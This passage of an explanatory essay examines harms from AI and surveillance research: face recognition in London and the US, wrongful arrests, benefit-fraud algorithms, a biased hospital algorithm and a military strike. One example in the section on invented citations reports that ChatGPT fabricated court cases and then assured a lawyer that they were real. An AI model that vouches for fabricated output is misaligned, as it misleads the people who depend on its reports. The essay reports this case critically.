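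Kalluri and colleagues counted only uses stated in the papers and patents. They argue that nobody can therefore blame their findings on "bad actors" who misuse innocent research. This is right for the papers they read by hand but only partly right for the patents, because a company's patent shows what the company intends, and the researchers it cites may have intended something else.

### When "object" means a person

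The study also shows how an author can leave a harm of this kind out of a paper before reaching the checklist. Several of the papers and patents define "object" to include people. In one paper on how people handle things, "objects" explicitly includes human body parts. Another, on improving object classification, never mentions humans in its text, but tiny print in its first figure lists "person", "people" and "person sitting" among the classes. A third, on finding the most noticeable regions of an image, mentions no people in its text or figures, though its test data include people walking on a pavement.

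Myra Cheng, who co-wrote the study, called this "dehumanizing people quite literally" in an interview for 404 Media's *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, and said it makes separating a method from its consequences easier. There is also an innocent explanation, since the same algorithm can often find a dog, a bus or a pedestrian, and "object" is a convenient word for all of them. Kalluri and colleagues show that the wording obscures who the target is, but not that authors chose it for that purpose.

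The effect on disclosure is the same either way. Researchers who have written about objects for eight pages can sincerely believe that their work doesn't concern people, and a reviewer who reads only the text can believe it too. The figures and test data are a better guide to whom a method is for.

### Recognising ethnicity from faces

Some research goes further and sorts people by a shared trait. In *Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition* (2018), Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained algorithms to distinguish the faces of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, from those of Koreans and Tibetans. By then the Chinese government was detaining large numbers of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, in camps it describes as re-education centres.

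In September 2019 four researchers asked Wiley, the journal's publisher, to retract the paper. Wiley opened an investigation, which was still going on more than a year later when Van Noorden (2020) described the case in a *Nature* news feature, *The ethical questions that haunt facial-recognition research*. Van Noorden also noted that journals from Springer Nature, Elsevier and the engineering society IEEE had published papers on recognising Uyghurs and other Chinese minorities.

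The purpose of retraction helps explain the slow response. Journals normally retract papers because the results are unreliable or because the researchers broke the rules of research ethics, for instance by using photographs without consent. A paper can be sound on both counts and still describe a capability that helps a state persecute a minority. Making the algorithm more accurate would have been worse for the Uyghurs, even though it would have improved the paper by the usual standards.

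Conferences now have rules on the capability itself. The NeurIPS *Code of Ethics* states that surveillance "should not be used to predict protected categories", which would ordinarily include race and religion. It also strongly discourages any work that could be used to deny people their rights to privacy, speech or freedom of religion.

### Live face recognition in London

London's Metropolitan Police use live face recognition. A camera scans the faces of everyone who passes, software compares them with a watchlist of people the police are looking for, and officers decide how to respond to each alert. According to the force's annual figures, in *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), the cameras scanned more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025, and the police made 962 arrests as a result. More than a quarter of those arrests were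 of people involved in violence against women and girls.

Only ten alerts were false, and none led to an arrest. False matches are a serious problem in other police uses of face recognition, but they are rare enough here that the effects of correct operation are easy to see.

Accuracy makes scanning on this scale practical. The Met tested fixed cameras in the south London district of Croydon between October 2025 and March 2026. More than 470,000 people walked past, and the system produced one false alert, according to *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. The police made 173 arrests. If the software had wrongly flagged one face in a thousand, officers would have had about 470 false alerts, nearly three for every arrest, and would probably have given up. A researcher who reduces that error rate protects passers-by from wrongful stops but also makes it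 worthwhile to scan them all.

In Croydon the police scanned about 2,700 people for each arrest. The Met immediately and permanently deletes the biometric data of anyone not on the list, which removes one danger, a permanent record of everybody's movements. In a 2026 statement on the government's plans, William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, called live face recognition intrusive and wrote that it conflicts directly with the rights to privacy, free movement, free expression and peaceful assembly. Kalluri and colleagues cite a long-standing view in surveillance studies that the possibility of being watched is enough to make people censor themselves. The police figures cannot settle whether that is happening in Croydon, because they do not count people who avoid the street.

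In *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*, Jacques (2025) reports that the cameras produced 2,077 alerts in the year to September 2025. Police made fewer than half as many arrests. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2025) objected that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. Many were on the list for another reason, such as a court order restricting what they may do. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, officers used the system to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. The system had also correctly identified the other 79, whom officers stopped but did not arrest for a breach.

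The police would count those 79 stops as supervision, and many Londoners would agree. One offender the cameras identified in Lewisham went to prison because he was using a browsing app that hid his search history, which a court had forbidden. Whether the stops were worth it depends on how much supervision people should accept after a conviction, which better software cannot settle.

In June 2026 the Met announced that by the end of the year it would install dozens of fixed cameras in central London to scan hundreds of thousands of faces a day (Foot, 2026, *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition*). At that rate, the cameras would scan as many faces in about two weeks as the Met scanned in the year to September 2025. The human rights organisation Liberty asked the police to pause until Parliament had passed a law.

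### Bans on systems that work

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, bans some systems for what they do when they work as intended. The *Research Ethics* guidelines of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) summarise these bans and make authors responsible for complying where the Act applies.

| Practice on ICML's list | Does the ban depend on a bad result? |
|---|---|
| Manipulating people's decisions subliminally or deceptively | Yes, significant harm, actual or reasonably likely |
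| Exploiting age, disability or social and economic status to influence behaviour | Yes, significant harm, actual or reasonably likely |
| Classifying people by their social behaviour or personality | Yes, detrimental or unfavourable treatment |
| Predicting from personality traits whether someone will commit a crime | No |
| Building face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images | No |
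| Inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons | No |
| Inferring race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data | No |
| Collecting biometric data in public in real time for law enforcement, with very limited exceptions | No |

None of these bans has an exception for accurate systems, so even a perfect classifier of race from faces is illegal when it falls under the ban. In the last five rows, legislators did not wait for proof of harm in each case, which suits systems that do a little harm to each of many people.

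The bans on ICML's list have applied since 2 February 2025, and the newer ban on nudification tools is also in force as of December 2026. ICML's summary is slightly stricter than the Act on crime prediction, which the Act bans only when it is based solely on profiling or personality traits. The Act also exempts systems developed and used only for scientific research, so publishing a paper on inferring ethnicity is not in itself a breach. A researcher can therefore comply with the Act and still have a serious harm to disclose.

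Of the Act's bans, the one on live face recognition by police has the most important exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction or trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. They need a national law that permits it and, except in urgent cases, prior permission from a judge or an independent authority. The Act does not bind the Met, because Britain is outside the EU, but checking whether sex offenders at a carnival are keeping to their conditions would be hard to fit into these exceptions.

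British police rely on more general laws. In 2026 the Met won a court case over its facial recognition policy. The court found that the policy complies with human rights law, according to the Met's statement, *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*. On 4 November the government announced plans for a dedicated law, set out in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The plans include independent tests for bias, which deal with incorrect outputs. To limit harm from correct operation, police would be allowed to use the cameras only when doing so is proportionate and officers believe that wanted people could be in the area.

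Wanted people could be almost anywhere in a city of nine million, so much depends on how the law defines "proportionate". Webster welcomed the plans on 17 November but asked how the law would measure necessity and proportionality. The bill had not yet reached Parliament. A new watchdog would be able to seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules, a stronger remedy than any warning to users.

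### Displaced work

Like surveillance, job loss is a harm that grows with a system's success. If a translation system is good enough for a publisher to stop hiring translators, it has worked as its makers intended, and the translators lose work. The publisher and its readers gain, perhaps by more than the translators lose, but the translators don't share in that gain.

The evidence from 2026 on whether AI is already causing job losses is mixed, and most of it concerns young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *No Widespread Displacement...* (August 2026) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below their peers'. The Banque de France found in *Generative AI* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total headcount has not discernibly fallen. Statistics Canada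 found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026).

The Canadian result is a good reason not to blame AI for every fall in youth hiring, since something else must be reducing hiring in jobs that AI barely affects. The findings are more consistent with a modest effect on who gets hired than with mass redundancy. Authors can't predict how many jobs one paper will eliminate, but they can usually be more specific than "improves efficiency" by stating which task the system takes over and who does that task for a living.

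### Should authors weigh these harms, or legislatures?

Defenders of this research have a good case on the benefits. Face recognition solves crimes, and the Met's 962 arrests in a year are hard to dismiss. The Home Office also cites a 10.5% drop in crime in Croydon, but this is weaker evidence because it compares the area only with itself a year earlier. The Met's guide *Live Facial Recognition* also lists safeguarding vulnerable people as a purpose, and the EU's exception for missing people shows that even legislators who distrust the technology see a use for it. A researcher who described only the scanning of crowds would give a one-sided account.

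Another argument is that parliament, rather than computer scientists, should set the balance between privacy and safety. Computer scientists have no special knowledge of policing and no mandate to make that choice. A parliament can hear from victims of crime as well as from protesters, and voters can remove it. The Met reports that about 80% of Londoners support its use of the cameras, and an author who disapproves has no obvious right to overrule them.

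These are reasons for researchers not to decide whether a technology's benefits outweigh its harms, but they can disclose both without deciding. A paper on face recognition can mention both finding missing children and scanning crowds. A legislature that has to weigh these uses needs to know what the technology can do, and it learns little from papers that call people "objects".

Authors can also point out a harm before legislatures usually act on it. The British government opened its consultation on a new legal framework on 4 December 2025, after the Met had scanned more than three million faces in a year. Kalluri and colleagues put the usual gap between a paper and a patent that builds on it at three to four years. That would be enough time for a public debate if the paper gave people a reason to start one.

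A researcher who writes a paper on tracking people across cameras cannot predict whom the police will put on a watchlist, but does know how far away the method works, how poor the image can be, whether a hat or a mask defeats it, and whether the error rate is now low enough to scan a whole street. A parliamentary committee would struggle to find out these facts for itself.

The argument for leaving the matter to legislatures also depends on the legislature being accountable to the people under surveillance. Londoners have such a legislature, but the Uyghurs did not. Anyone in the world can read a published method for recognising Uyghur faces, including people in countries without an accountable legislature.

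## Harm from incorrect outputs

An incorrect output causes harm only when a person or another program acts on it. The process usually has four steps: a system makes an error, a person or program acts on it, someone is harmed, and the victim tries to have it put right.

All four steps took a few minutes in Sherwood, Arkansas, in February 2026. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over* (2026) reports that a camera misread an SUV's licence plate, and officers detained an innocent couple at gunpoint while their six-week-old baby sat alone in the back. The officers realised their mistake and uncuffed the couple. In other cases the last step has taken years, and the delay caused much of the harm.

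### Who bears each kind of error

A false positive occurs when a system finds something that is not there, such as a match between photographs of two strangers. A false negative occurs when it misses something that is there, such as a match between two photographs of the same person. The two errors often harm different people.

| Use | Who bears a false positive | Who bears a false negative |
|---|---|---|
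| Searching for a suspect's face | An innocent lookalike | The suspect's next victim |
| Detecting benefit fraud | An honest claimant | Taxpayers |
| Screening for cancer | A healthy patient, who has needless tests | A sick patient, who goes untreated |

Most of these systems compute a score and raise an alert when it passes a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false positives and more false negatives, so whoever sets it also decides who bears the errors. A benefits agency loses money when it misses fraud but loses little when it accuses an honest claimant, which gives it a reason to set the threshold low. Readers can't see this choice in a paper that reports only overall accuracy, because that figure counts both kinds of error together.

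### The arithmetic of a face search

To identify a stranger in a picture, police use software that compares the picture with a large set of stored photographs. The software scores each photograph for similarity and returns the closest ones as candidates. Even very accurate software can return mostly innocent people.

Suppose the set holds 1,000,000 photographs, each of a different person, and the software wrongly matches 1 in 100,000 pairs of photographs that show different people. This is its false match rate. The search should then produce about 1,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 10 false candidates. If the person sought is in the set and the software has a 95% chance of finding them, the expected number of correct candidates is 0.95. The share of candidates who are correct is therefore 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 10), or about 9%.

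| False match rate | Expected false candidates | Share right if the person is in the set | Share right if the person is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | about 9% | 0% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | about 49% | 0% |

Software with a false match rate ten times lower is still right slightly less than half the time. If the person is not in the set, every candidate is wrong however good the software is, and police seldom know in advance whether the person is in it. If the person is in the set in only half of all searches, the shares in the third column fall to about 5% and 32%.

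Real sets can be much larger. The Florida system FACES held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, according to the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) that Robert Dillon's lawyers filed against police there. At a false match rate of one in a million, a search of that many images would return about 38 false candidates. London's live cameras compare faces with a much shorter watchlist, which helps explain why they produce so few false alerts.

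Dillon's lawyers also warn against misreading the similarity score. A score of 93% is the software's measure of how similar two faces are, not the probability that they belong to the same person. In a big enough set of photos, several strangers may score that high.

### Wrongful arrests in the United States

Dillon is one of 15 people publicly known to have been wrongfully arrested in the US after police relied on a false match, according to *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents him. The ACLU's lawyers used the same figure in July 2026. They do not name Alain Vizcay Osorio, whose lawsuit in Kentucky made news in November and who would be at least the sixteenth. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives a lower count of at least nine as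 of March 2026.

Even the higher count is probably far too low. Police in Oklahoma arrested Kimberlee Williams in June 2021, and the public learned of her case only in April 2026. Someone who pleads guilty to avoid a longer sentence may never learn that software was involved. Nobody knows how many searches American police have run, so the count can't be turned into an error rate.

In November 2023, a man tried to lure a child out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. A sheriff's employee ran grainy footage of the man through face recognition software, which listed Dillon, a commercial crabber who lives more than 300 miles away, as a possible match. A restaurant worker also picked Dillon's photograph from a lineup. According to the complaint, the officer who applied for the warrant did not mention that the suspect was said to be a "regular" at the restaurant, or that a search of licence plate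 records had found no sign of Dillon's vehicles in the county. Dillon spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to post bond. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges, but his mugshot is still online.

The police say they had evidence beyond the face recognition match. Two witnesses identified Dillon from a group of similar photographs, Biometric Update reported, and the local sheriff, T.K. Waters, told a news outlet that a match alone would not be enough for an arrest. Jalil Richardson spent nearly three months in jail over a car theft, and in his case the sheriff's office also cited an identification, saying the victim had picked him from a lineup, according to Common Dreams.

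A lineup is weaker evidence than it seems when software has chosen the suspect. When software wrongly picks an innocent person, it does so because that person resembles the culprit. Police then choose the other photographs to resemble the suspect, so the people in them usually look less like the culprit than the suspect does. A witness who picks the closest face is therefore likely to repeat the software's error. Dillon's lawyers say this happened in more than half of the 15 cases.

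An incorrect output can also be passed on without any mention that it came from software. In the Williams case, which Yu and Wessler of the ACLU describe, a bank investigator sent a picture of a fraudster to an email list, and somebody on the list ran it through face recognition and replied with Williams's name. The investigator told police in one Maryland county that the match came from software. Police in two other counties heard only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's case. Williams spent six months in jail, although she had never been to Maryland and social media posts tagged with her location could have shown that she was in Oklahoma.

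Better algorithms would help somewhat. Most of the people wrongly arrested were Black, though Dillon is white, and government tests have found that most algorithms perform unequally across groups. The top-ranked ones now show very small differences, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. But an algorithm that treated every group equally would still return lookalikes when the culprit is not in the set, and detectives could still fail to check alibis.

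Lawsuits have been an unreliable way to get redress. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, after facial recognition falsely matched her and the victim picked her from a lineup. In August 2025 a judge dismissed her suit, finding that her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause (Insurance Journal, *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest*, 2025). The judge in Osorio's case, however, refused to dismiss it, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026).

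The detective in Osorio's case allegedly relied on the match alone, while the detective in Woodruff's case also had a witness identification from a lineup. A lineup that repeats the software's error can therefore protect the officer in court. Detroit, under a settlement, and Indiana, by law, have closed this gap by requiring more than a match and a lineup. A written policy that calls a match only a lead is not enough, since the departments in both the Osorio and Dillon cases had one.

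Dropping the charges does not always clear a person's name either. Angela Lipps of Tennessee spent six months in jail over a bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. Ratanpal (2026) reports in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* that Fargo's police chief apologised to the community but not to her, and that her lawyer says the city has never formally stated that she was not involved. In another Jacksonville case, a police report still existed after a judge ordered it expunged, according to Payne (2026) in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*.

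### False accusations of benefit fraud

Benefits agencies can make mistakes on a much larger scale than detectives, because a computer can send thousands of letters a week. Three of the best-known cases come from Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands, and only the Dutch one used machine learning.

| System | How it worked | Scale of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS, Michigan, 2013–2015 | Fixed rules compared records and issued fraud findings | About 44,000 findings overturned |
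| Robodebt, Australia, 2015–2019 | A fixed rule averaged yearly income | About 433,000 people with unlawful debts |
| Childcare benefits, Netherlands, model in use 2013–2019 | A model that learned from past cases picked claims for staff to check | More than 40,000 parents recognised as victims of the wider scandal |

MiDAS looked for discrepancies between what unemployed people and their former employers had reported. It sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account the person no longer used, and treated no reply within ten days as grounds for a finding of fraud. The state demanded the money back with a penalty of four times the amount, and took some of this from wages and tax refunds. Raji, Kumar and colleagues recount in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) that Brian Russell had to file for bankruptcy and that the state took two years to clear him.

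The state's first review overturned 93% of some 22,000 fully automatic findings. A later, larger review overturned 85% of the fully automatic findings and 44% of those in which staff had played some part. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but human involvement did not make the findings reliable. Victims sued in 2015, and in 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million.

Robodebt wrongly treated people's average income as what they earned each fortnight. For example, a student might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lose the job and correctly claim benefits for the second half. Averaging spreads the income over all 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each, so the student appears to have worked all year and to owe the benefits back. The arithmetic is correct, but it gives the wrong income for individual fortnights. People who disputed a debt had to find payslips that were sometimes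 years old.

An appeal could succeed without stopping the scheme. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not challenge the ruling in a higher forum, where the ruling would have become public, and kept sending letters for more than two years. In November 2019 it conceded that averaging was unlawful. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

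The Dutch tax authority's model gave each application a risk score, based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and staff examined the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International found that staff were not told why a case had received a high score. A harsh reading of the law magnified any error, since a parent with a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution might have to repay a whole year's benefit, often thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

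The model was only partly responsible for the Dutch scandal, because investigators also pursued all the customers of childcare agencies they distrusted. The systems in Michigan and Australia used simpler technology but were no safer. In all three places, the authorities treated an output as proof and left people to disprove it, often without telling them what they were accused of.

### Invented citations and wrong voting advice

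Language models pose a different problem because their errors can look like finished work. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers submitted a brief citing six fake court decisions generated by ChatGPT. One of them had asked the chatbot whether the cases were real and received a reply that they were. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

The opposing lawyers in that case looked up the citations and couldn't find them. In a Georgia divorce case, *Shahid v. Esaam*, the trial judge signed an order that relied on two nonexistent cases before anyone caught the error. The wife had to appeal, and in 2025 the appeals court threw out the order and fined her husband's lawyer.

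The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. It contained about 120 cases in May 2025 and just over 500 that November, and it has since passed 1,000. Some of the rise must come from judges and opponents checking more carefully. The database only covers errors that reached a court and came to light, so it leaves out invented citations that nobody checked or that a lawyer caught before filing. In most of the recorded cases, the main harm was probably a fine or wasted time.

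Wrong advice about voting is harder to undo than an error in a court filing, which an opposing lawyer may catch. If a chatbot gives the wrong registration deadline, the voter may not notice until it is too late to register, and the election will not be held again for them.

### Does the ethical debate assume that systems work?

Raji and colleagues argue that much of the debate on AI ethics tacitly assumes that the systems do what their sellers claim. Research on fairness, for example, often looks for the best balance between accuracy and equal treatment, which assumes that the original model was accurate enough to make that balance worth finding. Audits of hiring tools check whether different groups pass at similar rates but rarely ask whether the tool can identify good employees. Even critics can spread the sellers' claims by warning that a product manipulates voters when nobody has shown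 that it can.

To describe what goes wrong, the researchers took a database of more than 800 AI controversies and selected 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed. They sorted the failures into four groups:

- impossible tasks, such as inferring from a face whether someone is a criminal;
- engineering failures, such as a bad design or a missing safety feature;
- failures after deployment, for instance when conditions change or somebody attacks the system;
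- communication failures, in which the seller overstates what the product can do.

The first group matters most for disclosure, because an author who reports a high error rate for a criminality detector implies that a better one might work, when no version could. The cases came from controversies that had already attracted attention, so they show how systems fail but not how often.

The researchers also conclude that people can weigh the benefits and drawbacks of a product that works, but that a product that doesn't work should not be on the market. This applies well to MiDAS, since hardly anyone would defend a fraud detector whose findings are mostly wrong. It applies less well to chatbots. A chatbot that answers most voting questions correctly helps many people and misleads some, so its makers and users still have to weigh the benefit against the harm.

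Raji and colleagues described fears about losing control of highly intelligent AI as "extremely premature". That part of their argument looks weaker now, because AI has become far more capable since 2022. Their point about individual products has held up better, because a model can excel at mathematics and still give a voter last year's deadline. Their complaint has also had some effect. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), an assessment written for governments, lists "product functionality issues" among the risks of general-purpose AI.

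The conferences were a partial exception, since NeurIPS has asked about failure from the start. Authors therefore have a place to write about errors. They often have two, which creates a separate problem.

### Why a limitation is not yet a harm

Many papers have a limitations section, which covers where a method performs badly or where the evidence for it is thin. Disclosing harm from incorrect outputs also requires explaining who suffers from the errors and how. Authors who have written about limitations may easily think they have already done this.

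ACL Rolling Review asks about limitations and risks in separate questions. Its example of a limitation is a speech-to-text system that cannot reliably caption online lectures because it fails on technical jargon. This describes a weakness of the system without mentioning anyone who depends on the captions. To disclose the harm, an author would also need to explain how the errors affect those people.

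| Stated as a limitation | Stated as a harm |
|---|---|
| The system fails on technical jargon. | A deaf student reads wrong captions in a chemistry lecture and cannot tell which words are wrong. |
| Accuracy falls on dim or blurred images. | Police search with a blurred image and arrest a lookalike, who stays in jail until somebody checks an alibi. |
| The model sometimes cites sources that do not exist. | Someone who can't afford a lawyer files an invented case and has to pay a fine. |

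The statements on the right also suggest remedies that those on the left do not. Better captions would help the student, but so would marking the words that the system transcribed with low confidence. Protecting a lookalike from wrongful arrest requires a rule that police must check an alibi first, which no improvement to the software can supply.

Not every limitation leads to harm. A method that runs slowly on large datasets may only waste a researcher's time. A list of limitations would also leave out accurate surveillance, which harms people without making any errors.

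Authors have more incentive to disclose limitations than risks. ACL Rolling Review promises authors that it will instruct reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations, but makes no such promise in its question on risks. Limitations are also more comfortable to write about because they point to future work, as in "we leave robustness to blurred images for later". Describing who an incorrect output would harm takes little guessing about how strangers will use the work, because the author intended the use and has usually measured the error. For instance, if a face search method has a false match rate of one in a million, its author can add that a search of a million photographs will return about one innocent person.

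## Cases that fit two categories or none

An author sorting a harm into one of the three categories has to decide whether the use was intended and whether the output was correct. The NeurIPS checklist doesn't define "intended" or "correct." The use could be one intended by the researchers who wrote the paper, the company that sells a product based on it, or the person who uses the product. An output could be correct because it matches the labels in the training data, accomplishes the task the makers describe, or serves the purpose for which somebody bought the system. These definitions lead to the same category in simple cases, but in others the same harm can fall into different categories depending on which definitions the author uses.

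### A hospital algorithm that predicted costs well and illness badly

Large US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The help is expensive, so hospitals use software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product.

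Obermeyer and colleagues had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. For each patient and year, the algorithm computed a risk score from the previous year's insurance claims. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. The researchers compared the scores with how ill the patients turned out to be, using diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs.

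At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. To estimate how many places Black patients lost as a result, the researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

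The developers had trained the algorithm to predict health-care costs, and it did this about equally well for Black and White patients. But Black patients had less access to care, and their care cost about $1,800 a year less than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The algorithm therefore scored Black patients as if they were healthier.

| Standard for "correct" | Was the output correct? | Resulting category |
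|---|---|---|
| The training label: future health-care costs | Yes, about equally for both groups | Harm under correct operation |
| The stated task: predicting complex health needs | No, it understated Black patients' needs | Harm from incorrect outputs |
| The real purpose: helping the patients who would benefit most | Unknown, because hospitals assumed that the sickest would benefit most | Unclear |

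Misuse is possible too. If researchers had published the same method to help insurers plan their budgets, a hospital that used it to find the sickest patients would be using it for a purpose the researchers did not intend.

The stated task is probably the best standard for disclosure, because hospitals rely on it when they buy the product. The training label is the most convenient standard but also the most misleading. Researchers usually measure a model's accuracy against the label, so the accuracy figure can't show that the label was badly chosen. An author who checked only how well the model predicted costs would have found nothing to disclose.

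Changing the label fixed much of the problem. NIHCM's *Research Insights*, a summary from a health-care foundation, reports that the bias falls significantly when the model takes account of health status as well as spending. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the findings come from one algorithm at one medical centre, but the algorithm's manufacturer found the same bias in its national data on about 3.7 million patients. Obermeyer's team worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted both health and cost, which reduced the bias in those data by 84%.

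### Police searches with a sketch or a lookalike

In April 2017 a camera in a New York pharmacy recorded a man apparently stealing beer. The picture was so pixelated that the police department's face recognition system returned no useful match. A detective thought the man looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so detectives searched with clear photographs of Harrelson instead. They chose a man from the candidates it returned, and police eventually arrested him.

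Georgetown University's Center on Privacy & Technology calls this practice misuse in *Garbage In, Garbage Out*, which also describes police searching with forensic sketches that artists draw from a witness's memory. Klum, Han and colleagues (2013) tested a commercial product on such sketches in *Sketch Based Face Recognition*. The software returned 200 candidates from a set of 10,000 photographs, and the right person was among them in 4.1% to 6.7% of searches, depending on the type of sketch. Picking 200 photographs at random would have succeeded 2% of the time.

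These searches also lead to errors, though it is hard to say exactly what the software got wrong. If it returned the men who most resembled Harrelson, it worked correctly, but the detectives wanted to know who stole the beer, and the software had no information about that.

It is also unclear whether all of these searches were misuse. Cognitec, the company whose software Klum and colleagues tested, promoted its products for identifying people in sketches, so a police officer who searched with a sketch was using the software as advertised. The researchers who developed the underlying methods may have intended them only for photographs. The harm comes from incorrect outputs if the vendor's intention defines proper use, but from misuse if the researchers' intention does.

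Both descriptions are useful because they suggest different remedies. Software could reject a drawing or warn the user that the results are unreliable, and an author could report how well a method performs on drawings. Software can't easily detect that a photograph shows a lookalike, because a sharp photograph of an actor is an excellent input, so only a rule for detectives would stop that kind of search.

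### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in the city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). In the first 24 hours of the war, American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform that runs on software from Palantir.

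The Pentagon's investigation of the strike began in March and included interviews with service members involved in it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Until it does, the public has to rely on press reports citing US officials, who blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. All three could have contributed, but they belong in different categories.

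Outdated intelligence suggests an incorrect output. If an old record listed the building as a military target and the system passed that record on unchanged, the output matched the data but was wrong about the building. Better software might not have helped unless it also checked the record's age.

The ignored warnings are harder to classify. If a person gave them, they are weak evidence about the software. If the software gave them, its output was correct and its users disregarded it. By the checklist's wording, that would be harm under correct operation, but the label is odd because the disaster might not have happened if people had acted on the output.

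Over-reliance would be unintentional misuse if the makers expected officers to examine each target properly. But Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that militaries deploy these systems mainly to generate as many targets as possible, and that operators have an "exceedingly small" window for review. If the military wanted the system for speed, hurried approval is close to the intended use.

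Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Former officials similarly told O'Connor that AI-supported systems in the war largely performed their tasks as programmed. Both statements could be true even if the software contributed to harm, since the hospital algorithm also caused harm while doing what its developers had trained it to do. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features to prevent such harm and so don't get them. A system without those features can meet its specification and still help to kill civilians.

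A company that supplies one component may know even less about how that component is used. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

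An error of this kind can also happen without AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. Lewis thinks that civilian deaths often result from false assumptions that nobody checks, and that AI can speed up this sort of mistake if it merely copies how the military already works. This seems the most plausible general account so far, though it doesn't establish what happened in Minab.

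### Harms that none of the three categories covers

The questions about use and output apply only once somebody is using a finished technology. Research can do harm before then, through the data, labour and energy it uses.

Microsoft published MS-Celeb-1M, a set of about ten million photographs of some 100,000 people, gathered from the web without their consent. It withdrew the set in 2019, but *Mitigating dataset harms requires stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) found that researchers went on using copies and derivatives. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) reported that workers in Kenya took home less than $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. OpenAI used the labelled text to train a filter. *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2022) put the emissions from training one large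 language model at about 25 tonnes of carbon dioxide for electricity alone, or about 50 tonnes with the manufacture and idle time of the equipment.

These harms would exist even if nobody ever ran the resulting model. NeurIPS covers most of them in its Code of Ethics, under a separate heading for harm caused by the research process, so an author who reads only the guidelines on broader impacts could easily miss them. Under the Code, authors must pay crowdworkers at least the local minimum hourly rate. They should also ask people for consent before building a dataset about them, or explain why they could not, and stop using datasets that the creators have withdrawn.

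Other harms appear only when many systems operate together. Suppose five employers each use software that wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants. If the five programs make their errors independently, the chance that all of them reject a given good applicant is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If all five employers use the same program and it scores the applicant identically each time, the chance is 1 in 10.

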